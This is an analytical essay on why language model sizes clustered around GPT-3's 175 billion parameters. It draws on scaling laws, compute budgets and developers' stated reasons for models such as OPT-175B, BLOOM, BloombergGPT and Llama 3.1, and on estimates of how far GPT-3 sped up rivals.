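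Some invented figures show why this might leave few models just above the limit. Suppose that training costs $100,000 per billion parameters and that splitting a model across machines adds $2 million in engineering. A model with 20 billion parameters, which fits on one machine, costs $2 million. One with 25 billion has to be split and costs $4.5 million, more than twice as much. One with 100 billion costs $12 million, which lowers the cost per billion parameters from $180,000 at 25 billion to $120,000.

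The authors were confident that the threshold exists but did not know whether the real engineering cost was high enough to matter. None of the practitioners they wrote to named it as a major factor in deciding how far to scale.

Running a finished model takes less memory than training it, but a similar limit applies. A single processor could hold a model of 20 billion parameters but not one of 40 billion. EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, gave this as a reason for stopping at 20 billion. The paper cites an estimate that about 90% of all machine learning computation goes into running models, which would give developers a strong reason to stay under the limit. But a finished model is easier to split across processors than one in training, because information flows through it in only one direction. Meta's OPT-175B needed 16 processors to run, even though it was released to widen access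 to large models.

Unequal budgets could also produce a gap in model size. Google and OpenAI could afford models that a university could not, and each developer could use scaling laws to estimate roughly how large a model its budget would support. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* describes a similar divide before GPT-3, when a group of models from large corporations broke away from the main trend in 2015 or 2016 and used 100 to 1,000 times as much training compute as other models of the same year. But budgets alone don't account for the gap, because rich companies built models on both sides of it. DeepMind's Retro, for example, had 7 billion parameters. If money were the only constraint, some of these companies' models should have fallen in the gap.

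### The record-setting hypothesis

The remaining explanation was that competitors needed either a comparably large model or a new idea to beat GPT-3. According to Villalobos and colleagues' summary of the paper, researchers have an incentive to build the cheapest model that can outperform earlier ones. Those competing with GPT-3 would therefore build models above the gap. Others could stay below it, since a model with 40 billion parameters would cost more than a small one and still not beat GPT-3.

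The authors favoured this hypothesis because the larger and smaller models were notable for different things. Of the 14 large models they listed from GPT-3 onwards, ten had set a record for generating text (six in English, three in Chinese and one in Korean). Of the 15 smaller models, only Microsoft's Turing-NLG had set a record for generating English text, and it came out three months before GPT-3. The rest were notable for such things as understanding text, Arabic or Japanese, programming, speech recognition or a new training method.

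They based these reasons on a quick look at the papers' abstracts, and were still unsure that the hypothesis could explain the whole gap. They couldn't rule out the engineering thresholds, and thought several causes had probably acted together.

The evidence is also partly circular, because setting a record was one of the ways a model could enter the dataset. A general language model of 40 billion parameters built in 2021 that fell short of GPT-3 would not have counted as notable unless it attracted many citations or users, so the dataset would show a gap that didn't exist in reality. Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model is a real example. Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, which describes an earlier version of the dataset, acknowledges a bias towards larger models built to test how big a model can be. These biases can't explain everything, because a mid-sized model could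 also have qualified through a new method or a record in another task, as many small ones did. But they make it harder to tell whether developers avoided the range or built models in it that didn't become well known.

Villalobos and colleagues themselves raised a different problem. If a sudden jump in size creates a gap, earlier jumps should have created gaps too. They counted about four tenfold jumps among language models, and no gap followed Word2vec, a 2013 system with around 10 billion parameters.

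Word2vec is a poor comparison, though. It stores a list of numbers for each word in its vocabulary, so its parameter count grows with the vocabulary, and only a few of the parameters are used for any given word. According to Epoch AI, training it took 3.9 × 10^16 FLOP. DistBelief NNLM, a language model from nine months earlier, had taken 67 times as much. A rival could have matched Word2vec's size with little compute and had no particular reason to try. GPT-3, by contrast, took nearly 20 times the training compute of Turing-NLG, the previous dense record holder. The paper makes a similar point, suggesting that the 2020 jump differed in its cost and in the new importance of scaling laws. The other two jumps, from a translation system called Hiero and from IBM's Watson, date from years with few models in the dataset. The objection therefore mostly fails, but only one case is left to support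 the hypothesis.

The lack of growth above the gap is harder to explain away. If every new record required a larger model than the last, model sizes above the gap should have risen. The estimated trend is flat, with an upper bound of only about 60% growth a year, while models below the gap were tripling in size. The language models alone show a slight decline, but their trend is level without two early mixture-of-experts models from Google.

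The table below shows some of the best-known dense models. The training compute comes from Epoch AI.

| Model | Developer | Published | Parameters (billions) | Training compute (10^23 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 | 3.1 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | 178 | 3.7 |
| FLAN | Google | September 2021 | 137 | 20 |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | September 2021 | 204 | 2.0 |
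| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and NVIDIA | October 2021 | 530 | 8.6 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 | 6.3 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | 70 | 5.8 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 | 25 |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 175 | 4.3 |

The largest size rose from 175 to 540 billion parameters in two years, but the average stayed flat because other developers built models at or below GPT-3's size. Of the eight later models in the table, five had more parameters than GPT-3 and seven used more training compute. The hypothesis is therefore better supported as a claim about compute than as one about parameters. Chinchilla is the clearest example, since DeepMind beat GPT-3 with a model less than half its size by training it on much more text. The hypothesis allowed for this in its clause about new ideas.

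Some of the models in the cluster also don't look like attempts to beat GPT-3. Three of the ten record setters wrote Chinese and one wrote Korean, while OpenAI had trained GPT-3 mostly on English. A developer could have set a Chinese record with a much smaller model. One that built a larger model might have wanted to outdo other Chinese developers, or it might have concluded from GPT-3 that very large models work (a demonstration effect). Meta's OPT-175B and BigScience's BLOOM (176 billion parameters) matched GPT-3's size almost exactly, but Lohn notes that neither performed at the state of the art. If the record-setting hypothesis were right, developers with little interest in records should have stayed below the gap.

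### When the gap closed

The gap in model sizes first ran from Turing-NLG's 17 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, but it had been narrowing since 2021. FLAN and then Chinchilla lowered the upper end to 70 billion, and EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX raised the lower end to 20 billion. By July 2022, when Villalobos and colleagues published, the upper end was 3.5 times the lower end, down from about ten times. They expected the gap to disappear within a couple of years.

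In February 2023, less than a year after the paper came out, Meta published a family of language models called LLaMA. The largest had 65 billion parameters, which put it inside the gap. LLaMA soon had well over 1,000 citations, so it qualifies for the paper's dataset. The gap therefore lasted less than three years, or less than two if AlphaCode counts.

Both remaining explanations can account for this. Under the record-setting hypothesis, the gap should close once developers learn to beat GPT-3 without exceeding its size, which Chinchilla had shown how to do. Under the engineering explanation, the threshold should rise as processors gain memory, and it did. In 2024, NVIDIA sized its 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 to run on a single machine with eight processors, according to *Compute-intensive models*, a public table of AI systems.

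The original test is hard to repeat on newer models. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was OpenAI's first model with an undisclosed parameter count, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. In early 2025, the *Compute-intensive models* table listed parameter counts for only four of the 16 models with the most training compute, and one of those counts was speculative. The four counts range from 123 billion to 500 billion. The public data are too sparse to show whether there is a new gap among the largest models.

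Epoch AI has also changed its rules for inclusion. It now also counts a model as notable if it cost more than $1 million to develop, which favours large models even more than the old rules did. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes the data, explains that even a "confident" record may be wrong by a factor of three on its least certain figure. An error that large is almost as wide as the gap itself, which was a factor of 3.5.

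Whether a mixture-of-experts model falls in the old gap can depend on whether one counts its total parameters or only those active for each token. *LLM Timeline*, an online list of model releases, has two examples from March 2026. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade-2 has 30 billion parameters in total, which is inside the gap, but only 3 billion are active. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro has more than a trillion in total, far above the gap, but its 42 billion active parameters would put it in the middle.

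### Who left and who spent more?

Villalobos and colleagues drew a broader prediction from the record-setting hypothesis. They expected a sudden jump in model size to make poorer groups abandon a task and richer ones spend more, at least where scaling laws are reliable.

The evidence that poorer groups gave up is mixed. Among the language models that Epoch AI lists between GPT-3's release and June 2022, LUKE used the most training compute of any built by universities and public institutes alone, about a seventeenth of GPT-3's. But universities already relied on companies for their largest models before GPT-3. Carnegie Mellon University, for instance, developed XLNet with Google in 2019. Some smaller organisations also kept training large models. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, trained Jurassic-1 on 800 processors and set a record with it, and EleutherAI trained GPT-NeoX on only 96. After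 LLaMA, smaller models were again competing with GPT-3, so any deterrent effect of GPT-3's size did not last.

The richest developers went on to use more compute. Epoch AI found in 2024 that the training compute of the top models had grown about fivefold a year at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and sevenfold at Meta. But these trends started between 2012 and 2017, well before GPT-3. Among the ten largest language models at any time, compute growth slowed to about fivefold a year around the middle of 2020, though the estimated date could be off by more than a year either way. Epoch AI suggests that language models had grown unusually fast because they started from a low base, and that they slowed once they had caught up with the largest models elsewhere in AI.

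Spending followed a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* reports that the cost of a final training run roughly tripled each year across all systems from 2009 to 2022, but grew only about 60% a year for the largest systems after September 2015. If GPT-3 led OpenAI's richest rivals to spend more than they had planned, the effect was too small to appear as faster growth in these figures. GPT-3 could still have kept growth from slowing further, or changed which companies built the largest models and when.

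## How did developers say they chose the size of their models?

Developers who explained a model's size usually gave one of two reasons. Some wanted a model close to GPT-3, often in another language or open to outside researchers. Others had a fixed amount of computing time and used a scaling law to find the best size for it. The developers of two of the seven models in the table below advertised a size record, but none of the stated reasons is that the model had to be larger than a rival's to succeed. This is some evidence against competitive pressure, but a lab that calculates a model's size from its computing budget could still have set that budget with a rival in mind.

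The stated purposes come from the developers' papers, except for the wording for Megatron-Turing NLG, which comes from the title of its launch post. The ratio compares each model with the largest dense model of known size from any earlier month.

| Model and developer | Published | Parameters (billions) | Ratio to largest earlier dense model | Stated purpose or reason | Rival model mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
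| PanGu-α, a Chinese team using Huawei's chips | April 2021 | 207 | 1.2 | Research on Chinese-language models, since GPT-3 was mostly English and hard to access | GPT-3 |
| HyperCLOVA, Naver | September 2021 | 82 | 0.4 | Questions that the GPT-3 paper had covered less, such as other languages | GPT-3 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG, Microsoft and NVIDIA | October 2021 | 530 | 2.6 | "the World's Largest and Most Powerful Generative Language Model" | None in the title |
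| OPT-175B, Meta | May 2022 | 175 | 0.3 | A model like GPT-3 that outside researchers could study | GPT-3 |
| BLOOM, BigScience | November 2022 | 176 | 0.3 | The best use of a grant of computing time | GPT-3, for comparison |
| BloombergGPT, Bloomberg | March 2023 | 50 | 0.1 | A scaling law applied to a fixed budget | None in the calculation |
| Llama 3.1 405B, Meta | July 2024 | 405 | 0.8 | A scaling law applied to a fixed budget | GPT-4, for quality |

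### Models built in answer to GPT-3

Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) called GPT-3 revolutionary for applications in *PanGu-α*, because one model could handle many tasks without being retrained on new labelled examples for each. But outsiders could use GPT-3 only through OpenAI's limited service, and OpenAI had trained it mainly on English. The team therefore proposed to train a model with up to 200 billion parameters to promote public research on Chinese-language models.

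This is a demonstration effect, but OpenAI's restrictions on access made it stronger. If GPT-3 had been freely available and good at Chinese, the team would have had less reason to build a substitute. A leading lab that keeps its model closed can thus cause others to build large models even if they aren't trying to win its customers.

The team's stated purpose explains why they built a large Chinese model, but not why they gave it 207 billion parameters. They trained it on only about 42 billion tokens, according to a comparison in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (Le Scao, Wang and colleagues, 2022). That implies roughly 5 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute, a sixth of GPT-3's. Under one version of the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published a year after the model's release, the best model for that much compute would have had about 20 billion parameters.

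The advice available in 2021 favoured larger models than that. The team may also have valued size for its own sake. They reported that PanGu-α was, to their knowledge, the largest Chinese language model. They trained it with Huawei's MindSpore software on 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend chips, so a very large model was a good advertisement for the software and the chips.

Microsoft and NVIDIA may have had a similar motive. In the title of their launch post for Megatron-Turing NLG, cited by Villalobos and colleagues, they claimed the size record and named DeepSpeed and Megatron, their software for training a model across many processors. NVIDIA also sells the processors. A company in this position can gain from a record even if few people use the model. Megatron-Turing NLG trained on about 270 billion tokens, or half a token per parameter, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3.

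Naver's paper on HyperCLOVA, *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (2021), describes an 82-billion-parameter "Korean variant" of GPT-3. (Epoch AI also lists a 204-billion-parameter version.) Naver's stated aim was to study matters that OpenAI had reported on less, including languages other than English and how models of different sizes perform. Naver also had commercial uses in mind, since the paper covers three applications inside the company and a tool that lets non-experts build their own. The 82-billion-parameter model achieved the best results to date on various Korean tasks, so a developer could lead in its own language with less than half of GPT-3's parameters.

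Parameter counts exaggerate how far some of these models went beyond GPT-3. Yuan 1.0, from the Chinese company Inspur, had 245 billion parameters, 1.2 times as many as the largest dense model from any earlier month. But Inspur trained it on only 180 billion tokens, so it used about 16% less training compute than GPT-3. Villalobos and colleagues credit Yuan 1.0, PanGu-α and Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan with records for generating Chinese text.

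Google evidently wanted PaLM to be a better model, whether or not it also wanted the size record. PaLM was just 2% larger than Megatron-Turing NLG, which might suggest that Google was after the record, but Google could have taken it with much less compute. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) puts PaLM's training compute at roughly eight times GPT-3's, which is nearly three times Megatron-Turing NLG's.

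### OPT-175B, a copy for researchers

Meta openly copied GPT-3's size. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) wrote that they trained their models to "roughly match the performance and sizes" of the GPT-3 family. Only a few well-funded labs had full access to such models, which the team argued slowed research on problems such as bias and toxic language. Meta released the smaller OPT models and offered the largest on request to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry.

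The team also used most of GPT-3's technical settings. OPT-175B has the same width as GPT-3 and the same number of layers and attention heads (the components that relate each token to the others). Zhang and colleagues said they did this for transparency and to reduce the risk that training would become unstable. Their main changes were to the batch size, the amount of text the model processes between adjustments to its parameters.

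Training the model was risky. Over two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts. The model's error also rose sharply several times, and the engineers had to go back to an earlier saved copy and continue with smaller adjustments. A follower that uses a published design at its published size at least knows that someone has made it work, which can draw followers towards a leader's size even if they have no wish to beat it.

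The smaller OPT models reproduced six of the seven smaller sizes in the GPT-3 family. Meta also added models of 30 and 66 billion parameters, between OpenAI's two largest sizes of 13 and 175 billion. Both fall in the parameter gap, though Villalobos and colleagues counted only the largest model in each paper. The two added models help researchers study how a model's behaviour changes with size, but a developer interested only in beating GPT-3 would have had little use for them.

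OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks without examples in the prompt, and did somewhat worse on average with them. Meta had therefore trained for two months to reach about the level OpenAI had reported two years earlier, and by then PaLM was three times as large as OPT-175B.

Meta clearly chose OPT-175B's size because of GPT-3, and without GPT-3 it would have had no reason to choose that exact design. But Meta's stated goal was to match GPT-3, not surpass it, and it needed a model of similar size to make the results comparable. Meta may still have been competing for researchers or for a reputation as an open developer, but a technical paper is unlikely to mention such motives.

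Zhang and colleagues also pointed out that every new attempt to replicate a model of this size would add to the total energy used. Restricted access to GPT-3 had encouraged other groups to build duplicates, and open access to OPT-175B may have reduced the need for more.

### BLOOM, a size worked out from a grant

BigScience, the open research collective behind BLOOM, started with a grant of computing time on the French public supercomputer Jean Zay. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the grant came from GENCI, the French body that owns the machine. The project aimed to release a large language model publicly, at a time when companies built nearly all of them. More than 1,200 people eventually registered as participants.

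Le Scao and colleagues, who designed the model, explain how they got from the grant to a parameter count. BigScience had 18 weeks on 52 nodes, each with eight graphics processors. The team kept four nodes in reserve in case others failed. The remaining 384 processors, running day and night for 18 weeks, gave them

48 × 8 × 18 × 7 × 24 = 1,161,216 processor-hours

They assumed that each processor would perform about 10^14 useful operations per second, which comes to 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP in total. They lowered this further, to about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, to allow for delays and inefficiency. This was 23% more than GPT-3's training compute.

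The team then fitted a scaling law to their own small models. Their results agreed with those of Kaplan and colleagues, who advised putting most extra compute into a larger model. The law predicted that the best model for BigScience's budget would have 392 billion parameters and be trained on 165 billion tokens. If BigScience had followed this prediction, BLOOM would have been more than twice the size of GPT-3.

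The team treated 392 billion as an upper limit. BLOOM had to learn 46 human languages, and with only 165 billion tokens it would have seen very little of the rarer ones. They decided to train on 300 to 400 billion tokens instead. Since training compute is about 6ND, the budget C and the number of tokens D then determine the number of parameters:

N = C/6D

With C = 3.9 × 10^23, this gives about 216 billion parameters for 300 billion tokens and 162 billion for 400 billion tokens. Le Scao and colleagues chose a range of around 160 to 200 billion parameters.

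The team made the remaining choices on engineering grounds. They tested 20 possible designs for speed and memory use, and shortlisted two with 178 billion parameters and one with 176 billion. They rejected one of the larger designs because its attention heads were much bigger than those of other models. They chose the 176-billion-parameter design over the other larger one because it ran about 3% faster and would respond more quickly in use.

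BLOOM's training went almost exactly to plan, using 1,082,990 processor-hours. The model has 176 billion parameters and was trained on 366 billion tokens, which works out to 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP. BigScience had collected about 341 billion tokens, but Hoffmann and colleagues published their new scaling law while BLOOM was in training, and the team responded by training on another 25 billion tokens of repeated text.

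Under the new scaling law, the best model for BigScience's budget would have had only 50 billion parameters and been trained on a trillion tokens. Le Scao and colleagues doubted that they could have trained such a model even if they had known about the law in time, because they didn't have enough good multilingual text.

BLOOM is strong evidence that a developer can arrive near GPT-3's size without trying to beat GPT-3. A team that wanted a record could have used its own scaling law to justify building a 392-billion-parameter model. Earlier models still influenced the plan, because the budget allowed many combinations of model size and amount of text, and the team judged which were sensible partly by looking at what others had done. BigScience always intended to build a model with more than 100 billion parameters, and had already run trials with 104 billion. Le Scao and colleagues also described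 300 to 400 billion tokens as at the upper end for models of the size they were pursuing.

### Why 175, 176 and 178 billion?

GPT-3 and OPT-175B each have 175 billion parameters, BLOOM has 176 billion, and Jurassic-1, from the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs, has 178 billion. Their designs differ more than their sizes, which is a reason to doubt that the other developers all copied GPT-3.

A model of this kind consists of layers, which process the text one after another. Its width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. The number of parameters in the layers is about

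12 × layers × width²

so a developer can reach the same size with many narrow layers or fewer wide ones. The figures below come from Le Scao and colleagues and from Zhang and colleagues.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Layers | Width | Attention heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 | 96 | 12,288 | 96 |
| OPT-175B | 175 | 96 | 12,288 | 96 |
| BLOOM | 176 | 70 | 14,336 | 112 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 | 76 | 13,824 | 96 |

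The formula gives 174 billion parameters for GPT-3, OPT-175B and Jurassic-1, and 173 billion for BLOOM. Most of BLOOM's remaining parameters come from its large multilingual vocabulary.

Only OPT-175B has GPT-3's design, so copying GPT-3's settings can't explain the sizes of the other two models. BLOOM ended up similar in size to GPT-3 because it had a similar compute budget and a similar amount of training text. Any developer that uses about as much compute as OpenAI did, on about as much text, must end up with about as many parameters.

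AI21 probably chose the size of Jurassic-1 partly to imitate GPT-3 and partly to test a different shape. Jurassic-1 was slightly larger than GPT-3 and was trained on the same number of tokens, 300 billion, so its training used only about 2% more compute. But it had fewer and wider layers. A 2020 study had predicted that GPT-3 was too deep for its size and that a model with 175 billion parameters should have about 80 layers. Or Sharir co-wrote both that study and AI21's technical report on Jurassic-1. Keeping the size and the amount of text almost constant would have been a sensible way to test whether the new shape worked better. Having a slightly larger model than OpenAI's might also have helped AI21, a start-up, attract customers.

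Near-equal sizes are therefore poor evidence of competitive pressure, because parameter counts alone do not show why a developer chose a size. Meta wanted comparability, BigScience had a similar budget, and AI21 had at least two possible motives.

### How a new scaling law changed the answer

BloombergGPT, a model for finance, shows how much a size can depend on the scaling law that a developer uses. *BloombergGPT* (2023) describes a starting budget of 1.3 million processor-hours. The figures in the paper imply about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3's training compute and slightly less than BLOOM's. But Bloomberg's team used the law that Hoffmann and colleagues had published the year before. One of its formulas is

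log₁₀ N = 0.490 × log₁₀ C − 0.839

which gives about 50 billion parameters for that budget. Another gives 53 billion. Both also called for more than 1.1 trillion tokens, and Bloomberg had only about 700 billion.

Bloomberg's team chose a model with 50 billion parameters, the largest they could train on all their text while keeping about 30% of their compute budget for failures and restarts. BigScience had a similar amount of compute, but its model, BLOOM, is three and a half times as large, mostly because the two teams had different knowledge about scaling and different amounts of text.

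This also makes GPT-3's size seem an odd target in hindsight. By one of Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates, 175 billion parameters would be the best choice only for a developer with more than 14 times GPT-3's training compute and 4.3 trillion tokens of text.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the training budget of Meta's largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, as 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This was about 120 times GPT-3's budget and almost 50 times that of the largest Llama 2 model, which Meta had released the year before. To keep training stable, Meta chose a dense design over a mixture of experts. It then had to decide between a larger model and more training text.

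Meta's researchers ran many small experiments. They set several budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP, and at each budget trained models of different sizes, from 40 million to 16 billion parameters. A model that is too small for its budget can't make full use of the text, and one that is too large doesn't see enough of it. The loss therefore forms a U-shaped curve, whose lowest point marks the best choice for that budget. The researchers collected these lowest points and fitted a formula for the best number of tokens:

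D = A × C^α

Meta reported A = 0.29 and α = 0.53. Extending the fit to the full budget gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. The curves became flatter as budgets grew, so a small departure from the best size would make little difference. Meta chose 405 billion parameters and trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens.

The method is less precise than the closeness of 402 and 405 suggests. The full budget was 3,800 times as large as the largest experiment, and when extrapolating that far, a tiny error in α changes the predicted size a lot. The rounded constants in the paper give only about 10.5 trillion tokens, which would leave enough compute for a model of around 600 billion parameters. Changing α by less than 0.01 recovers Meta's figure. Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted their law in three ways, which give sizes from about 290 to 540 billion parameters for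 Meta's budget. Meta had good reason to trust experiments on its own text over these older fits, but a careful team could have chosen a noticeably different size.

Meta used different reasoning for the smaller Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. It trained them on much more text than the scaling law recommended for their size. This uses training compute less efficiently, but the resulting models are better than others that cost the same to run. Meta also used the 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller ones, so a company can have a use for a very large model even if most of its users choose a smaller one.

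### Choosing a size and choosing a budget

A scaling law can tell a lab which size is best for a given budget, but it cannot tell the lab how large the budget should be. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues shows why. For a fixed amount of compute, the best size balances the penalty for limited size against the penalty for limited data. With the constants used earlier for GPT-3, it works out to

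N ≈ 0.226 × √(C/6)

Ten times as much compute then calls for a model about 3.2 times as large, trained on about 3.2 times as much text.

| Training compute | Best size (parameters) | Best amount of text (tokens) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's, 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP | 52 billion | 1.0 trillion | 2.04 |
| 10 times as much | 164 billion | 3.2 trillion | 1.98 |
| 100 times as much | 517 billion | 10 trillion | 1.95 |

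Every row is a correct answer to the question of how large the model should be. The loss keeps falling as the budget grows, though by less each time, so the formula gives no reason to stop at one row rather than another. To choose, a lab must compare the cost of the compute with the value of a lower loss. If V(L) is what a model with loss L is worth to the lab and p is the price of compute, the lab wants the budget C that makes

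V(L) − pC

as large as possible.

A rival can change this choice by changing V. Suppose a lab plans a model in the first row, and a competitor then releases one in the second. The lab's model may attract few customers, and the lab may do better to move down a row. A demonstration effect could also raise V, and cheaper chips would lower p. In all three cases, the engineers would run the same calculation and could honestly report that they took the model's size from a scaling law.

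Meta chose OPT-175B's size first, and the training compute followed from it. A rival's parameter count can directly influence that kind of decision. BigScience, Bloomberg and the Llama 3 team started with a compute budget, so a rival could have had its main influence earlier, when someone decided how much compute to provide.

For BLOOM, GENCI made that decision. It is a public body with no language model to sell, so ordinary commercial competition is an unlikely explanation. GPT-3's example is a more plausible influence. GPT-3 had made famous the ability of large models to carry out new tasks from instructions alone, which *BLOOM* describes as one of their main attractions.

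Meta's compute budget for Llama 3.1 is harder to explain, because the paper takes the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP as given when it describes how the team chose the model's size. At the speed Meta reports for 16,384 processors, that much computation would take about 67 days without interruption. The number of processors and the length of a tolerable training run may have set the limit, although Meta used at most about 16,000 of the cluster's roughly 24,000 processors for this run. But Meta also had to decide to build a cluster of that size, and the scaling-law experiments can't explain why it did.

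The paper reports that Meta's 405-billion-parameter model performed about as well as GPT-4 on a range of tasks and came close to the best models available. Its main table of results includes two versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Meta would be expected to make these comparisons if it had set its budget to catch up with competitors, but they would be just as obvious to make if it had simply spent what it could afford.

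The leading American labs stopped publishing the sizes of their largest models around the time of GPT-4, and they don't publish their reasons for choosing those sizes either, which makes the question harder to settle. Most of the available explanations come from developers that wanted to share their models or methods, so openness and research are probably more common among the stated motives than they would be across the whole industry.

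Secrecy also changed what a follower could copy. In 2022 Meta could copy GPT-3's number of layers, width and parameter count from OpenAI's paper. In 2024 it had no such description of GPT-4, so if it was trying to match that model, it had to aim for similar test results and choose a budget it thought would achieve them.

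## Did GPT-3 make rivals scale up sooner than they would have?

GPT-3 probably made rivals scale up sooner, though perhaps only by some months. The most detailed estimate is that it brought forward DeepMind's and Google's work on scaling up language models by about six months, with a plausible range of one to 18 months. Much of the evidence also suggests that these labs learned something from GPT-3, which doesn't mean they were under pressure to beat it.

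The estimate comes from Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a Rethink Priorities report that examined how models like GPT-3 spread among developers. Cottier counted a model as "GPT-3-like" if it was dense, had learned to predict text one token at a time, and was trained with at least 10^23 FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's training compute. By September 2022 he had found 13 such models, including GPT-3. He also studied nine models more closely by reading the papers and questioning some researchers. Seven of the nine were GPT-3-like, and the other two, PanGu-α and EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, were clearly weaker.

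### Who followed, and when

The dates below are the ones Cottier gives or estimates. GPT-3's own paper appeared at the end of May 2020.

| Model and developer | Finished training | First announced |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher, DeepMind | December 2020 | December 2021 |
| HyperCLOVA, Naver | Not known | May 2021 |
| Jurassic-1, AI21 Labs | About June 2021 | August 2021 |
| PaLM, Google | About November 2021 | April 2022 |
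| OPT-175B, Meta | About January 2022 | May 2022 |

Nobody announced a comparable model for a year after GPT-3 appeared in May 2020. Cottier estimates that OpenAI needed about three months from the start of the GPT-3 project to a trained model, so a rival that was already close had time to publish well before Naver did. He infers that most of the followers started their projects after GPT-3 appeared. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show that GPT-3 was their only reason for starting. The chips that Meta used for OPT-175B could be up to six times as efficient as those OpenAI had used for GPT-3, and some of these developers would eventually have reached the same scale as computing became cheaper.

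DeepMind was the fastest. It trained Gopher for 920 hours in November and December 2020, so it had only about five months after GPT-3's publication to prepare. The other developers in the table took at least a year to announce anything, which suggests DeepMind had a head start.

The five-month lag doesn't prove that DeepMind started before GPT-3 came out. Cottier estimates that OpenAI's whole project took less time than that, and DeepMind could use Google's data centres, so it could have started afterwards and still finished in five months. Geoffrey Irving, the Gopher paper's last author, gives better evidence. He moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, and he told Cottier that DeepMind began scaling up language models soon after he arrived, for research on making AI systems do what people intend. He added that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push." So DeepMind was already scaling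 up its language models, and GPT-3 sped up that work.

Cottier estimates that Google took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3 with PaLM, and he attributes most of the delay to a lack of interest. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked with language models, told him that Google clearly had the resources to build something like GPT-3 even before OpenAI did, but she didn't know whether it would have been a priority. The delay may have been shorter than 18 months, though. PaLM was Google's first dense model with more parameters than GPT-3, but FLAN, which Google published in September 2021, had already used about six times GPT-3's training compute, according to Epoch AI's figures.

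Meta was the first developer to set out to replicate GPT-3 and succeed. It published OPT-175B 23 months after GPT-3, but according to Cottier the project took 78 days. Most of the 23 months therefore passed before Meta started, so the lag reflects when Meta decided to build the model more than how hard it was to build.

### How Cottier arrived at six months

Cottier first asked how much earlier GPT-3 arrived than an informed observer would have expected just before its release. He made three estimates and averaged them, giving the most weight to the one closest to what he wanted to measure.

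| Basis of the estimate | How early GPT-3 was | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| When the average trend in training compute would have reached GPT-3's level | 25 months | 0.3 |
| When the most compute-intensive models would have reached it | 2 months | 0.5 |
| The opinion of one researcher who had trained large language models | 12 months | 0.2 |

For the second estimate, he noticed that models with ten times as much compute as the trend line were common. He therefore looked for the date at which the trend would reach a tenth of GPT-3's compute, which was July 2020. The average is

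0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

and he gave it a 90% confidence interval of 5 to 17 months.

He then used the 11 months as a starting point to estimate how much earlier DeepMind and Google had done their work because of GPT-3. He lowered the estimate to six months because Turc had told him that GPT-3 impressed researchers as engineering but didn't surprise them, and because the leading developers had been growing more interested in large language models since 2018, which the compute trends didn't fully reflect. He also widened the interval to between 1 and 18 months, because he knew almost nothing about what DeepMind and Google had been planning.

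The result is an informed guess, as Cottier says. Two of his three starting estimates, 2 months and 25 months, lie outside the interval he gave for their average. The result depends heavily on how much weight the 2-month estimate deserves, which on its own would suggest that GPT-3 was hardly early. Even if GPT-3 was early, it may not have sped up rivals, because a model can arrive a year ahead of the trend without changing anyone's plans. A model also doesn't have to be early to persuade a hesitant lab to act.

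Cottier gives the same estimate, six months with the same interval, for how long another developer would have taken to discover GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind them if OpenAI had published neither. He based this estimate on the earlier one, so their agreement isn't further evidence for either.

If the estimate is right, DeepMind would have finished a model like Gopher around June 2021 without GPT-3, or by mid-2022 at the late end of the interval. In that case, GPT-3 made large models arrive sooner, but they would probably have arrived anyway. Because the estimate covers only timing, it doesn't show whether DeepMind would have stopped at, say, 100 billion parameters if OpenAI had not already reached 175 billion.

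### What drew attention to GPT-3

Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the factor that most sped up the development of similar models, followed by sponsorship of computing time, such as the French grant for BLOOM, and then free software for training large models. The ranking excludes what every such project needs, such as chips and engineers. A shortage of computing power was the main obstacle for developers.

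GPT-3 got little public attention at first. OpenAI released the paper without the blog post that usually accompanied its major results, and wrote it in a way meant to avoid excitement. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 or 2% of their later peak for about six weeks, then rose sharply after 11 July 2020 and peaked in the week of 19 July, once people with early access had begun to post examples of what the model could do. The posts that got the most attention showed it writing working computer code. The parameter count had been public since May, so the size record alone had not excited many people.

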